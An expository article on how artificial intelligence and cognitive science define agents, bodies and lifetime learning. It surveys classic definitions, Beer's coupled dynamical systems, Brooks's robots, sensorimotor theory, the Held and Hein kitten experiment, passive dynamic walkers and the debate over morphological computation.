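# Embodied agents that learn during their lifetime: definitions of agency and the role of the body in artificial intelligence

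## What do "agent", "body" and "lifetime learning" mean?

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to meet some goal or norm. A norm is any standard by which the system's activity can go well or badly. Agency is the capacity to sense and act in this way. A dog is an agent by this definition, and researchers also readily apply the word to robots, trading programs, computer game characters and language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Few researchers would object to this definition, but they disagree about how much more a system needs to count as an agent.

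One influential picture of an agent is based on animals. A rat's brain, a network of nerve cells, moves the rat's body, which changes what the rat sees and smells and so what it does next. Over weeks the rat also learns, and can run a maze that it couldn't before. The artificial counterpart is a neural network that controls a body, senses the results of its own actions and learns from them during its lifetime. The picture is attractive because the clearest examples of agency fit it. Whether thermostats, bacteria and most of the programs now sold as "AI agents", which don't fit it, are agents too depends on what we mean by a few words, most of which have several meanings.

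### The loop of sensing and acting

Russell and Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its sensors detect which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Its actuators, the parts that carry out actions, let it suck up dirt or move left or right. One possible rule is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. If the cleaner starts on A and both squares are dirty, it senses dirt and sucks. It then senses that A is clean and moves to B, where it finds dirt and sucks again. This closed loop, in which the cleaner's actions change what it senses and what it senses changes what it does next, is sensorimotor coupling.

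An agent's controller is the part that turns sensory signals into commands, and its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. Russell and Norvig distinguish this rule from the mechanism that implements it. In principle, an observer could write out any agent's policy as a table, with a row for every possible history of observations, without knowing the mechanism inside. The table would be infinitely long unless the observer limited the length of the histories. The same policy could therefore come from a neural network or a few lines of code, and the loop itself doesn't require either one.

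The loop between a real agent and its environment is less reliable than the one in the vacuum world. In *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of another standard textbook, Poole and Mackworth point out that sensors and actuators can both be noisy or broken, so an agent strictly controls only the commands it sends. An agent may also act in order to sense. For example, opening a cupboard to find out what is in it changes the world very little but gives the agent a good deal of information.

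### Four short definitions

Several well-known definitions from the 1990s compress this loop into a sentence, and each one relies on some word that it leaves unexplained.

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. The definition doesn't mention goals, a body or learning, and it doesn't specify what counts as perceiving or acting. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) points out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every computer program is an agent. Russell and Norvig partly concede this by noting that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", though this wouldn't help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems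 and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. This position is reasonable, but it replaces the question of whether a bacterium really is an agent with the question of whether treating it as one is useful.

Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, defines an agent as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment". The definition depends on what counts as trying and what counts as a goal. For Maes, a goal may be a state to reach, a reward to maximise or an internal need that has to stay within bounds, such as a battery's charge. Franklin and Graesser, discussing a slightly later version of her wording, found it unclear whether the definition excludes a payroll program, which also has a task. Maes calls an agent autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate sensor data to motor commands, and adaptive if it gets better at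 its goals with experience, so her definition of an agent does not require learning.

Only one of the four definitions, given by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer in 1995, requires a body. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reports that Beer defined an agent as an embodied system that pursues internal or external goals by its own actions, in continuous long-term interaction with its environment. This excludes the payroll program, provided that programs have no bodies. But "embodied" is at least as hard to define as "agent", and "its own actions" assumes that we can distinguish what a system does from what happens to it. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether a bird gliding on the wind is acting and whether the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease is agency, and Beer's definition doesn't answer either question.

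Franklin and Graesser's own definition sets the strictest conditions on the loop between sensing and acting. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses and acts there over time in pursuit of "its own agenda", and thereby affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails the last condition because its output does not normally alter what it reads next. It also fails on duration, since it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might pass. Agency also depends on the environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. A thermostat meets the definition, as Franklin and Graesser accept, and so does a bacterium. The weak point is "its own agenda", which they allow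 to come from evolution or from a designer. On that reading, the thermostat's agenda is whatever temperature somebody set, and one may doubt that such an agenda is the thermostat's own.

Barandiaran and colleagues extend these doubts to most short definitions of an agent, which they argue rest on intuitive notions of sensing, action and goal. They also argue that defining agents by their actions presupposes half of what needs explaining. They instead require self-maintenance, which means that a system's activity helps to keep it in existence. This is a much stronger requirement than any of those above.

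None of the four definitions requires a neural network or learning. Franklin and Graesser list learning as an optional property, along with mobility and "personality". The view of an agent as a neural network learning in a body is therefore much more demanding than the textbook definitions, and its defenders need to justify the additional requirements.

### What counts as a body

Beer's word "embodied" has at least four senses in current use. The simplest is having a physical body, of flesh or metal. A second is having a simulated body, such as a four-legged robot that exists only in a computer model but whose controller receives readings and sends commands much as it would in a real machine. A third is having a body that people can look at, such as a figure on a screen. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes its subject as dialogue systems with a virtual or physical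 body to represent them, and cites a study of how users perceive agents in the form of food. *CEAA* (2026), on virtual characters, equates embodiment with a visible presence in the environment, typically a human-like one.

The loosest definition of embodiment requires neither a particular appearance nor a physical body. *On Bots and Bacteria* (Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 1999) defines a system X as embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some states of E can disturb the state of X and some states of X can disturb the state of E. Software can meet this condition. Quick and colleagues demonstrated this with Phenomorph, a program that moved around the web roughly as a bacterium moves around a pond. It moved by following links. Keywords chosen by the user served as food, and finding them changed how likely the program was to keep going or to veer off at random. Quick and colleagues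 conceded that it could not yet home in on information as a bacterium homes in on nutrients.

A rock can also meet the condition. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, discusses Quick and colleagues' example of a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which counts as embodied because the wind disturbs the rock and the rock disturbs the flow of air. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, had already complained that nobody seems able to define embodiment in a way that excludes trivial cases. Quick and colleagues write that meeting their definition guarantees nothing interesting, and that what matters is the degree of embodiment. One might measure this by the capacity of the channels between a system and its surroundings or by the complexity of the interaction between them. Treating embodiment as a scale, however, does not settle how embodied a system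 must be to count as an agent.

Ziemke sorted the literature into six notions:

- *Structural coupling* is Quick and colleagues' mutual disturbance.
- *Historical embodiment* adds that the system's present form reflects a past of interaction with its environment. Living things qualify, and in Riegler's version so do programs that result from self-organisation instead of explicit design.
- *Physical embodiment* demands matter. It excludes software but keeps the granite, along with tables and chairs.
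- *Organismoid embodiment* requires a body like an organism's in form and senses, as in humanoid robots.
- *Organismic embodiment* requires a living body, one that produces and maintains itself, which ruled out every robot of Ziemke's day.
- *Social embodiment* concerns the part that posture, gesture and facial expression play between people, and largely cuts across the other five.

He considered one more notion, that a body connects to the world specifically through sensors and motors, but set it aside because he found it hard to say how these differ from other channels of influence. The distinction is hard to draw, but this is still the useful notion for questions about agency, because it picks out the part of the world that a controller works through. A body in this sense is the physical or simulated structure, with its sensors and actuators, through which a controller affects the world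 and is affected by it. Embodiment is having a body whose properties shape what the system can sense, do and learn.

How much a simulated body has in common with a physical one depends partly on its design. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines an agent as embodied when its sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state, so that events in the environment can alter them. Ordinary simulated learners already meet this definition formally, since rewards from the environment change their policies. A designer can go further and build a simulated agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or that can lose a limb.

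Recent surveys still disagree about whether avatars, the on-screen figures that stand for a program or a person, count as embodied. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta, 2025) counts avatars, smart glasses and robots, but excludes web-only agents with no visual form. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (Dai, Xiang and Yang, 2026) counts only agents with physical bodies, such as robotic arms and driverless vehicles, but notes that other writers include virtual agents. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes simulated agents alongside physical robots. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also allows a simulated body, provided the agent perceives and acts through it. By that test, a game character that sees from its own position and bumps into walls has a body, but a talking face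 whose lips move while the program behind it reads typed text does not.

Much of this is a difference of purpose. Fung and colleagues care about how users respond, and report that users trust embodied agents more, so appearance matters to them. They even call smart glasses embodied "from the user's perspective", although the wearer's limbs carry out any action. A face with no sensing or acting behind it is irrelevant to what makes something an agent.

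### Networks, weights and two timescales

Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, describes artificial neural networks as interconnected nodes that process data, usually in layers. Each node receives numbers from other nodes or from sensors, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols, a node with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on produces

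y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is a constant offset and f is the simple function. The connection strengths w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights.

Changing a robot's weights can change its policy, even if its body and wiring stay the same. For example, a toy robot might have two light sensors at the front, left and right, and two driven wheels, with each sensor connected to the wheel on the opposite side. If the two weights on these connections are positive, a lamp on the left excites the left sensor most, so the right wheel turns faster and the robot swings left toward the lamp. If the weights are negative, with an offset that keeps both wheels rolling, the same lamp slows the right wheel and the robot swings away.

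The signals inside a network change from moment to moment, but the weights change only when some procedure alters them. A network may therefore behave differently from one day to the next because its weights have changed, or only because its input or internal activity has. Researchers disagree about whether a change in activity alone counts as learning.

Weights, like the wiring of an animal's brain, can change across generations or within a single life. Evolution produces the changes across generations. For most artificial networks, training before deployment takes the place of evolution. Engineers adjust the weights over many trials and then release the finished network. Lifetime learning is lasting change in one individual's behaviour caused by its own experience.

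Russell and Norvig use two insects to illustrate the gap between acting and learning. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the entrance. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, inspects the inside, and comes out to drag the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will do so dozens of times. Both insects sense and act, and the wasp responds to the caterpillar's new position, but neither revises the routine that evolution supplied. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations (a stricter use of the word than Maes's). They add that built-in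 reflexes keep an animal alive long enough to learn.

The timescales are harder to separate for a machine than for a beetle. A robot's controller may practise in simulation for the equivalent of years, learning from its own trials throughout. If that period counts as training, the robot's life begins at deployment, perhaps with its weights permanently frozen. If it counts as part of the robot's life, the robot has been a lifetime learner all along. The usual convention is to count a robot's lifetime from deployment.

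### The claim and six cases

With these terms in hand, the picture of the embodied, learning network separates into four claims about the basic unit of agency:

1. It has a neural network.
2. It has a body.
3. Network and body form a loop with the world.
4. It learns during its life.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. A machine that plays back a fixed series of movements without sensing anything has a body but no loop, while a program that edits files and reads the results has a loop but, on most accounts, no body. Arguments in this area often shift between the claim about the loop and the claim about the body. Miller holds that agency requires a sense of embodiment because agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. But the loop consists of sensing and manipulating a world, so unless a loop needs a body, her reason supports the claim about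 the loop better than the claim about the body. The word "basic" is also ambiguous. It may mean that nothing without these four features is an agent, or only that other agents are best understood by comparison with things that have them.

Six cases put pressure on different parts of the claim. These are first-pass verdicts:

| Case | Neural network | Body | Loop with the world | Lifetime learning |
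|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward sugar | no | yes | yes | brief adjustment |
| Walking robot with a fixed controller | optional | yes | yes | no |
| Robot that learns on the job | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Language model in a software loop | yes | disputed | yes, through software | disputed |
| Ant colony | one in each ant | one for each ant | yes | disputed |

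A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists thermostats as agents, along with worms, companies and countries.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no neurons, yet it can follow nutrient gradients over five orders of magnitude of concentration. Quick and colleagues explain that its receptors cannot detect direction, and that the flagella, the filaments that propel it, have in effect two settings: "running", which is smooth swimming, and "tumbling", which points the cell in a random new direction. Chemical processes inside the cell keep producing molecular groups that encourage tumbling. Food inhibits this production, so the cell tends to keep running while the nutrient concentration rises. Methylation of the receptors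 pushes the cell back toward tumbling, even where food is already plentiful.

The walking robot's controller was written or trained beforehand and does not change afterwards. Fung et al. and Dai et al. both deny that pre-programmed machines are proper agents, but "pre-programmed" can describe either a machine that repeats fixed movements whatever happens or one that follows a fixed rule for responding to sensor readings, such as shifting its weight when it stumbles. The walking robot is the second kind, so the case against calling it a proper agent is weaker. *Physical AI* places a fixed feedback regulator and a system that adapts to changing tasks on the same continuum.

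A robot that learns while it works fits this description in full. Dong and colleagues say such robots run two loops. In the runtime loop, the robot works through a task, sensing and acting step by step. In the improvement loop, experience from one development cycle leads to changes in the model, the software around it or even the body before the next cycle.

The language model has a very large neural network, and its weights usually stay fixed while it works. It looks like an agent because of its harness, the software that gives it memory and tools and runs it in a loop. The harness assembles a text from memory, the model produces an output, a tool carries it out (by running a program, for instance), and the harness records the result and calls the model again. Dong and colleagues call a model with a harness but no body a "general agent". They also report evaluations from 2026 in which OpenAI's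 GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 issued low-level commands directly to robots. Their weights stayed fixed, so the same network can evidently acquire a body without being retrained.

In an ant colony, the neural networks and the bodies belong to the individual ants. Maes cites research on how social insects that follow simple local rules jointly produce a path to a food source. In such an account, no single ant needs to plan the path. If the colony is an agent, either its body consists of thousands of ant bodies or it has no body of its own. Choosing between these means deciding which parts of the world belong to the agent, that is, where to draw the agent-environment boundary.

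## What do the body and its loop with the world contribute to behaviour?

The claims that an agent needs a body and a loop with the world gained support in artificial intelligence as a reaction to an older way of building robots, in which the body played very little part. The controller in such a robot used sensor data to build an internal description of the surroundings, searched that description for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and sent those actions to the motors. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, worked this way in specially prepared rooms containing large painted blocks.

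### Brooks's case against internal models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised this method in two 1991 papers. In "Intelligence without Representation" he argued that a robot has little use for a detailed internal model, because the world is its own best model. A stored description goes out of date as soon as something moves, and any mistake in it carries over into the plan, whereas a robot that keeps sensing can correct itself as it goes. Brooks also argued that researchers who gave a program a tidy description of a room had already done the hard part themselves by deciding which facts mattered. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, and very little time after that to produce language and reasoning, so Brooks inferred that moving and perceiving are the harder problem. "Intelligence Without Reason" argued that the field had arrived at a picture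 of thought quite unlike animal intelligence partly because of the design of conventional computers.

Brooks built his robots' controllers in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors without using a central model. On a robot called Allen, one layer steered away from obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. The part of Herbert's controller that found cans drove the robot until a can stood in front of the arm. The part that moved the arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any message from the part that found cans.

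Herbert is good evidence that a robot can do some useful things without a map, but much weaker evidence about tasks where the relevant facts are out of sight, such as returning to a charger in another building. Brooks's position was also more moderate than his title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He rejected traditional schemes of representation and explicit goals inside the machine, but allowed "partial models of the world".

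Later work in robotics has supported Brooks's emphasis on the loop with the world more than his case against internal models. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, credits the early work with the lasting principle that the body, its actions and feedback from the environment help determine what an agent can perceive and learn. It also attributes a common weakness of current robot policies to the lack of such a loop. These policies carry out a series of movements without diagnosing errors along the way, so small deviations compound. But some of the newer systems it describes predict the results of an action to choose a better one, which is the kind of internal modelling Brooks wanted to avoid.

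Brooks's argument also leaves open whether the loop requires a robot. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that researchers can study complete agents in them at lower cost. If Etzioni is right, Brooks's argument supports continual sensing and acting, but he needs a further argument to show that a physical body matters.

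### Agent and environment as two coupled systems

Brooks described the loop in words and wiring diagrams. In 1995 Randall Beer, whose definition of an agent requires a body, gave it a mathematical form. He treated the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, that is, two sets of quantities that change over time according to fixed laws:

dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A))

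Here x_A is a list of numbers that describes the agent's state at a given moment, such as the activity of each of its neurons, and x_E does the same for the environment. The expressions on the left are the rates at which these states change. A and E are the laws that govern how the agent and the environment change, respectively. S, the sensory function, turns the environment's state into input for the agent, and M, the motor function, turns the agent's state into influence on the environment. The semicolon separates each system's own state from the input it receives from the other system.

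A robot on a straight track with a lamp at the zero mark makes a small example. Let p be the robot's position in metres, positive to the right of the lamp, and let u be its motor command, which is the only thing that changes inside the controller. To keep the agent as simple as possible, the example counts the wheels as part of the environment. The sensor reading is −p, so it shows how far away the lamp is and on which side. The two laws are

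du/dt = −u − kp

dp/dt = gu,

where k is the controller's sensitivity to the sensor and g is the speed that the wheels produce for each unit of command. Bigger wheels mean a bigger g.

Neither half does anything interesting alone. If someone holds the sensor reading fixed, the command drifts to a steady value and stays there. If someone holds the command fixed, the robot rolls along at constant speed. Joining the halves, by differentiating the second equation and substituting the first, gives

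d²p/dt² + dp/dt + kgp = 0,

which is the equation of a damped spring. When kg is greater than ¼, the robot overshoots the lamp and swings back and forth in shrinking arcs. When kg is ¼ or less, it creeps up to the lamp without passing it. With k = 1.25 and g = 1, a robot that starts at rest one metre to the right will run past the lamp, stop about 21 centimetres beyond it, come back, overshoot by about 4 centimetres and settle. If an engineer fits wheels a fifth of the size, so that g = 0.2, the overshoot disappears, although the controller is exactly the same.

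The robot's path depends on k and g only through their product, so we can't say how much of the swinging comes from the controller and how much from the wheels, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. In this sense, behaviour belongs to the coupled pair. Beer extended the point to success and failure by describing an agent's fit with its environment as a constraint that the pair's path must satisfy. If the constraint is to reach the lamp without running past it, the robot with small wheels succeeds and the other fails, although their controllers are identical.

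Beer found something similar in simulated insect legs whose neural controllers he had evolved by selecting the best walkers over many generations. Controllers that evolved with a leg-angle sensor always available tended to produce rhythmic stepping only while the sensor stayed connected, so the rhythm depended on the leg as well as the neural network. Two decades later, Beer concluded in the abstract *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that the unit for studying behaviour is the brain, body and environment together.

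One might worry that such equations only describe behaviour and don't explain it. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, considers a famous case in which the worry is serious. People who wag their two index fingers slowly can keep them either in step or in opposition, but when they speed up, only the in-step pattern survives. A single equation captures this:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

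φ is the difference between the two fingers' positions in the cycle, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Opposition (φ = 180°) is stable only while b/a exceeds 0.25. The equation predicts the switch out of opposition very well, but it has no terms for nerves, muscles or joints, so it doesn't explain why fingers move this way. Zednik argues that Beer's models are different because their variables stand for working parts, such as neurons, a body and nearby objects. They describe a mechanism with some parts outside the head.

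That seems right, but it doesn't make the formalism a theory of agency. Two pendulum clocks that disturb each other through a shared wall satisfy Beer's equations, but the equations don't identify either clock as the agent. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) points out that existing models of this kind describe agent and environment in the same mathematical terms. Beer later conceded in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematics of dynamical systems is not enough on its own to be a scientific theory. The equations can't identify agents without a goal or norm from elsewhere.

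### A simulated agent that looks by moving

Beer's best-known case, which he analysed at length in 2003, involves something closer to a cognitive task. Circles and diamonds fall one at a time toward a simulated agent that can move only left and right. It must catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Its eye is a fan of seven rays that each measure the distance to whatever they hit, and its network has fourteen neurons: seven for the rays, five in the middle and two for the motors. A genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the parameters of the best performers, set the connection strengths. The best agent scored close to the maximum.

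To do so, it first brought the falling object roughly to the centre of its view and then scanned from side to side beneath it. If the object was a circle, the scanning narrowed until the agent sat in its path, while if it was a diamond, the agent eventually moved away. When Beer replaced a circle with a diamond in mid-fall, the agent could still change course if the swap came early enough, so its choice developed gradually during the scanning.

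Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition*, stress that Beer's analysis found no clear neural correlate of either shape. If the agent had worked in the traditional way, one would expect something inside it to stand for "diamond". They take the categories to emerge from the dynamics of the agent and its surroundings together. Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to embodied approaches, called the analysis a tour de force in his commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, partly because telling shapes apart seems to need a more traditional explanation.

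An agent without a "diamond" neuron can still store information about diamonds. Its network has internal states that persist from moment to moment, so what it has already sensed can affect how it responds now. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) studied this with a variant of Beer's task in which agents had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agents had four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle, so a single glance was often ambiguous. The researchers measured how much information the network's internal states carried about the block beyond what the sensors carried at the same moment. This quantity rose as evolution improved performance, in both types of network they tried.

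Many simulated creatures seem to contradict the old claim in cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker version of the claim, that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having "beliefs" about its environment that it updates as its sensors respond. The theorem concerns only what an observer may attribute to the agent, so Brooks could accept it and still object to a central map. But it suggests that much of the disagreement over representation is about what counts as a representation. Beer's agent establishes the narrower point that a controller can sort objects into kinds without first constructing a description of them, provided that it can move.

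### Sensorimotor contingencies

In 2001 Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed a theory of perception in which seeing or touching is a skill. The skill is mastery of what they called sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensation changes with movement. For example, the pressure on someone's fingertips rises slowly when they squeeze a sponge and abruptly when they squeeze a stone. On this theory, feeling softness means knowing how to work with the first pattern, so softness is a quality of the interaction rather than of the sponge or the brain alone.

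The theory is attractive but its central term is loose, and "mastery" is worse. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, found that O'Regan and Noë's examples run together several kinds of regularity, and set out to define them with equations like Beer's. In their version the environment and the position of the body determine the sensor readings, the readings alter the agent's internal state, that state produces motor commands, and the commands move the body. They then distinguish four notions:

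- The *sensorimotor environment* is the set of ways in which sensation would change with any movement at all, whoever or whatever caused it. To find it, one cuts the link between the internal state and the motors, varies the motor command m freely and records the sensor reading s. Its local slope is ∂s/∂m. For the sponge, it includes the fact that pressure rises as the fingers close and vanishes when they open wider than the sponge.
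- The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths that the agent actually follows once the link is restored. Someone might squeeze until the resistance reaches a certain level, let go until the pressure is low, and squeeze again. The physics of sponges permits this rhythm but doesn't dictate it.
- A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps with a task. If the task is to tell soft sponges from hard ones, the rhythm works, because the fingers travel further before turning back on a soft sponge. Stroking the surface lightly would not help.
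- A *sensorimotor strategy* is an organisation of such patterns that the agent has come to prefer by some standard. A worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day will care about speed and may squeeze each one only once.

All agents with the same body in the same surroundings share the first of these, while the others depend increasingly on the particular agent. These distinctions help clarify O'Regan and Noë's odd case of a broken guided missile, which they credited with an "ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, the missile still has a habitat but lacks any coordination that tracks aeroplanes.

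They tested the distinctions on an evolved agent even smaller than Beer's. It moves along a circular track past bell-shaped bumps and has to approach the narrow ones and avoid the wide ones. It has a single distance sensor, and its network receives only the rate at which the reading changes. One neuron receives this signal, feeds back on itself and drives a second neuron, which sets the speed. Because the bumps vary in height and position, the agent cannot tell from a single reading which kind is present.

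The best evolved agent began to oscillate when it reached a narrow bump and worked its way toward the peak, but it moved away from a wide bump. The sensorimotor environment explained part of this behaviour. Because it had a left-right symmetry, the researchers predicted that reversing the motor signal would make the agent scan the opposite side of the peak but still discriminate between the bumps, and it did. But the two kinds of bump produced sensorimotor environments of much the same shape, with weaker changes on the gentler slope. To explain why the agent stayed at one and left the other, the researchers had to include the network, which for some inputs can settle into either of two speeds, about −0.2 and 0.6. Which speed it settles into depends on its prior state, so the timing and strength of the sensory changes matter. The body and the world therefore determined what the agent could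 sense, but its choice depended on the whole loop, including the network.

*Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* notes that sensorimotor theory mostly does not explain how an agent acquires its skills or how they change, and takes an account of this from the psychologist Jean Piaget.

### Moving oneself and being moved

If perception depends on mastering the effects of one's own movements, an animal that sees the world move past without causing the motion should perceive less well. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1963 with ten pairs of kittens. They raised eight pairs in darkness until one kitten in each was strong enough to pull the apparatus, at about eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had already spent some time in the light while held still. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a kind of carousel inside a striped drum. One kitten walked about in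 a harness, and bars and chains transmitted its movements to a small gondola carrying the other, so that both saw roughly the same changing view.

The kittens that had walked soon stretched out their paws when lowered toward a surface. They also avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a glass sheet laid over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. The kittens that had ridden did neither reliably. *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites the experiment to show that interaction is vital to cognitive development, and uses it to argue that artificial agents should also learn by acting.

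That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. The tests measured whether vision could guide a kitten's movements, so they don't show that the passive kittens failed to see. The deficit was also short-lived, as the passive kittens passed the tests after running free in a lit room for 48 hours. Even in the gondola, they could turn their heads and shift their legs. They may simply have paid less attention, because nothing they saw mattered to what they did. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported a result that supports this explanation. Kittens that couldn't walk about, but had something interesting to watch, also learned to avoid the deep side. With ten pairs of kittens, one can be confident of a large effect on these tests, but of little else.

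Broader developmental evidence supports the same conclusion as Held and Hein's kitten experiment, though less dramatically. *Perception as self-organizing interaction*, a 2026 review, reports that perceptual abilities emerge together with self-generated movement, and that altering the link between action and sensation, for instance with tools or virtual environments, changes what people perceive. These findings suggest that moving oneself is an excellent way to learn to guide movement by sight, but it is probably not the only way. The kitten experiment is even weaker evidence about machines that learn from recordings of other agents' movements.

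### Bodies that make control easier

In all these cases the body supplies a controller with something to sense and a means to act. A well-shaped body can also make part of the controller unnecessary. The standard example is the passive dynamic walker, which Tad McGeer described in 1990. It is a pair of legs with no motor, sensor or electronics, and it walks down a gentle slope much like a person.

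The body tips forward over the leg on the ground, which acts as an upside-down pendulum, while the free leg swings through like an ordinary pendulum. Each time a foot lands, the machine loses some energy in the impact, and the drop in height from one step to the next replaces it. If the machine goes slightly too fast, it loses more energy than the slope supplies and slows down, and if it goes slightly too slowly, it loses less and speeds up. The gait therefore recovers from small disturbances without the controller that most robots use for this.

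Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, which is the energy a machine uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it covers. A passive walker uses energy equal to its weight times the height it loses, so its cost of transport is the height lost per metre travelled, or 0.025 on a slope that falls 1 metre in 40.

A machine that can only walk downhill is of little use, so Steven Collins and colleagues reported in 2005 on three robots that added small motors to designs of this kind and walked on level ground. The robot built at Cornell had a total cost of transport of about 0.2, much the same as a person's. The estimate for Honda's humanoid Asimo, which tightly controls the angles of its joints, was 3.2, or sixteen times as much. Counting only the mechanical work done by the actuators, the Cornell robot's figure was 0.055 against 1.6 for Asimo. A further robot, from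 MIT, learned to walk in under twenty minutes, since its body already did most of what walking requires. (Evolution can also shape bodies that speed up learning.)

Asimo used more energy than the Cornell robot partly because it could also climb stairs and turn corners. The other two robots, whose builders had not aimed for low overall consumption, used more total energy than Asimo for their weight and distance, although their legs did very little mechanical work. Still, the comparison shows that a machine with a very simple controller can walk with about as little energy as a person, relative to weight and distance, if its legs already tend to swing in the right way.

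*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) turns this into a general result about how large a controller has to be. Suppose a robot has ten on-off sensors and six on-off motors, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sensor readings and 2⁶ = 64 possible commands. A policy that may choose commands at random has to assign a probability to each command for each reading. The probabilities for a given reading add up to one, so this takes 63 free numbers per reading, or 64,512 in all. Each added sensor doubles the total, so a network that can represent every such policy has to grow exponentially with the number of sensors.

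A real body removes most of these possibilities. Some combinations of readings never occur, because a leg can't be raised and planted at the same time. Different commands may also have the same result, as when two motors push against a joint that is already at its limit. Suppose, for illustration, that only 20 readings ever occur and that the commands produce only 3 distinguishable movements. Then 20 × 2 = 40 numbers are enough to cover everything the robot could do. Montúfar and colleagues proved that a network whose size is set by these constraints can generate all the behaviours available to the body, and they checked the prediction on a six-legged walking machine. The predicted size was about the smallest at which the controller still worked.

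The theorem makes the body's contribution measurable, which talk of "clever bodies" usually doesn't. It doesn't imply that bodies with more constraints are better. "All possible behaviours" means all those that a particular body can produce in particular surroundings, so a robot welded to the floor would need an even smaller controller. A smaller controller is an advantage only if nobody wanted the behaviours that the body rules out.

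### Does the body compute?

Researchers often describe such results as the controller offloading computation to the body, and they call what the body does morphological computation. Vincent Müller and Matej Hoffmann argued in 2017 that this description is usually misleading, because a process can make a computation unnecessary without itself being one. A passive walker doesn't calculate when to swing its leg, any more than a ball calculates its path down a hill. If swinging under gravity counted as computing, so would nearly every other physical process, and the description wouldn't distinguish bodies from other physical systems.

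Müller and Hoffmann divide the supposed cases of computation by the body into three groups. In some, the shape of the body makes control easier, as in the passive walker. In others, it makes perception easier. A housefly's eye, for instance, has facets packed more densely toward the front, which compensates for objects seeming to move faster at the side than ahead, so simpler circuits can detect motion. Only the few remaining cases are computation proper. Kohei Nakajima and colleagues provided one in 2015 with a soft silicone arm in a tank of water. They fed a signal in through a motor at the arm's base, measured its bending with sensors along its length, and took a weighted sum of the readings as the output. With suitable weights, the sum reproduced functions that depended on the recent history of the input, because the wobbling arm retained traces of it. Using a body to compute differs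 from merely having one that moves well because someone encodes an input, lets the body transform it and decodes an output.

A defender of morphological computation can fairly reply that the simpler controller is what matters, and that Montúfar and colleagues measured this simplification by the number of parameters a controller needs. But that number can fall because the problem has become easier, as well as because something else is solving it, so a lower number doesn't show that the body computes. Müller and Hoffmann accept that bodies contribute a great deal to intelligent behaviour, but deny that the contribution has to be a computation to count. The embodied view can drop the word "computation" without losing anything it needs.

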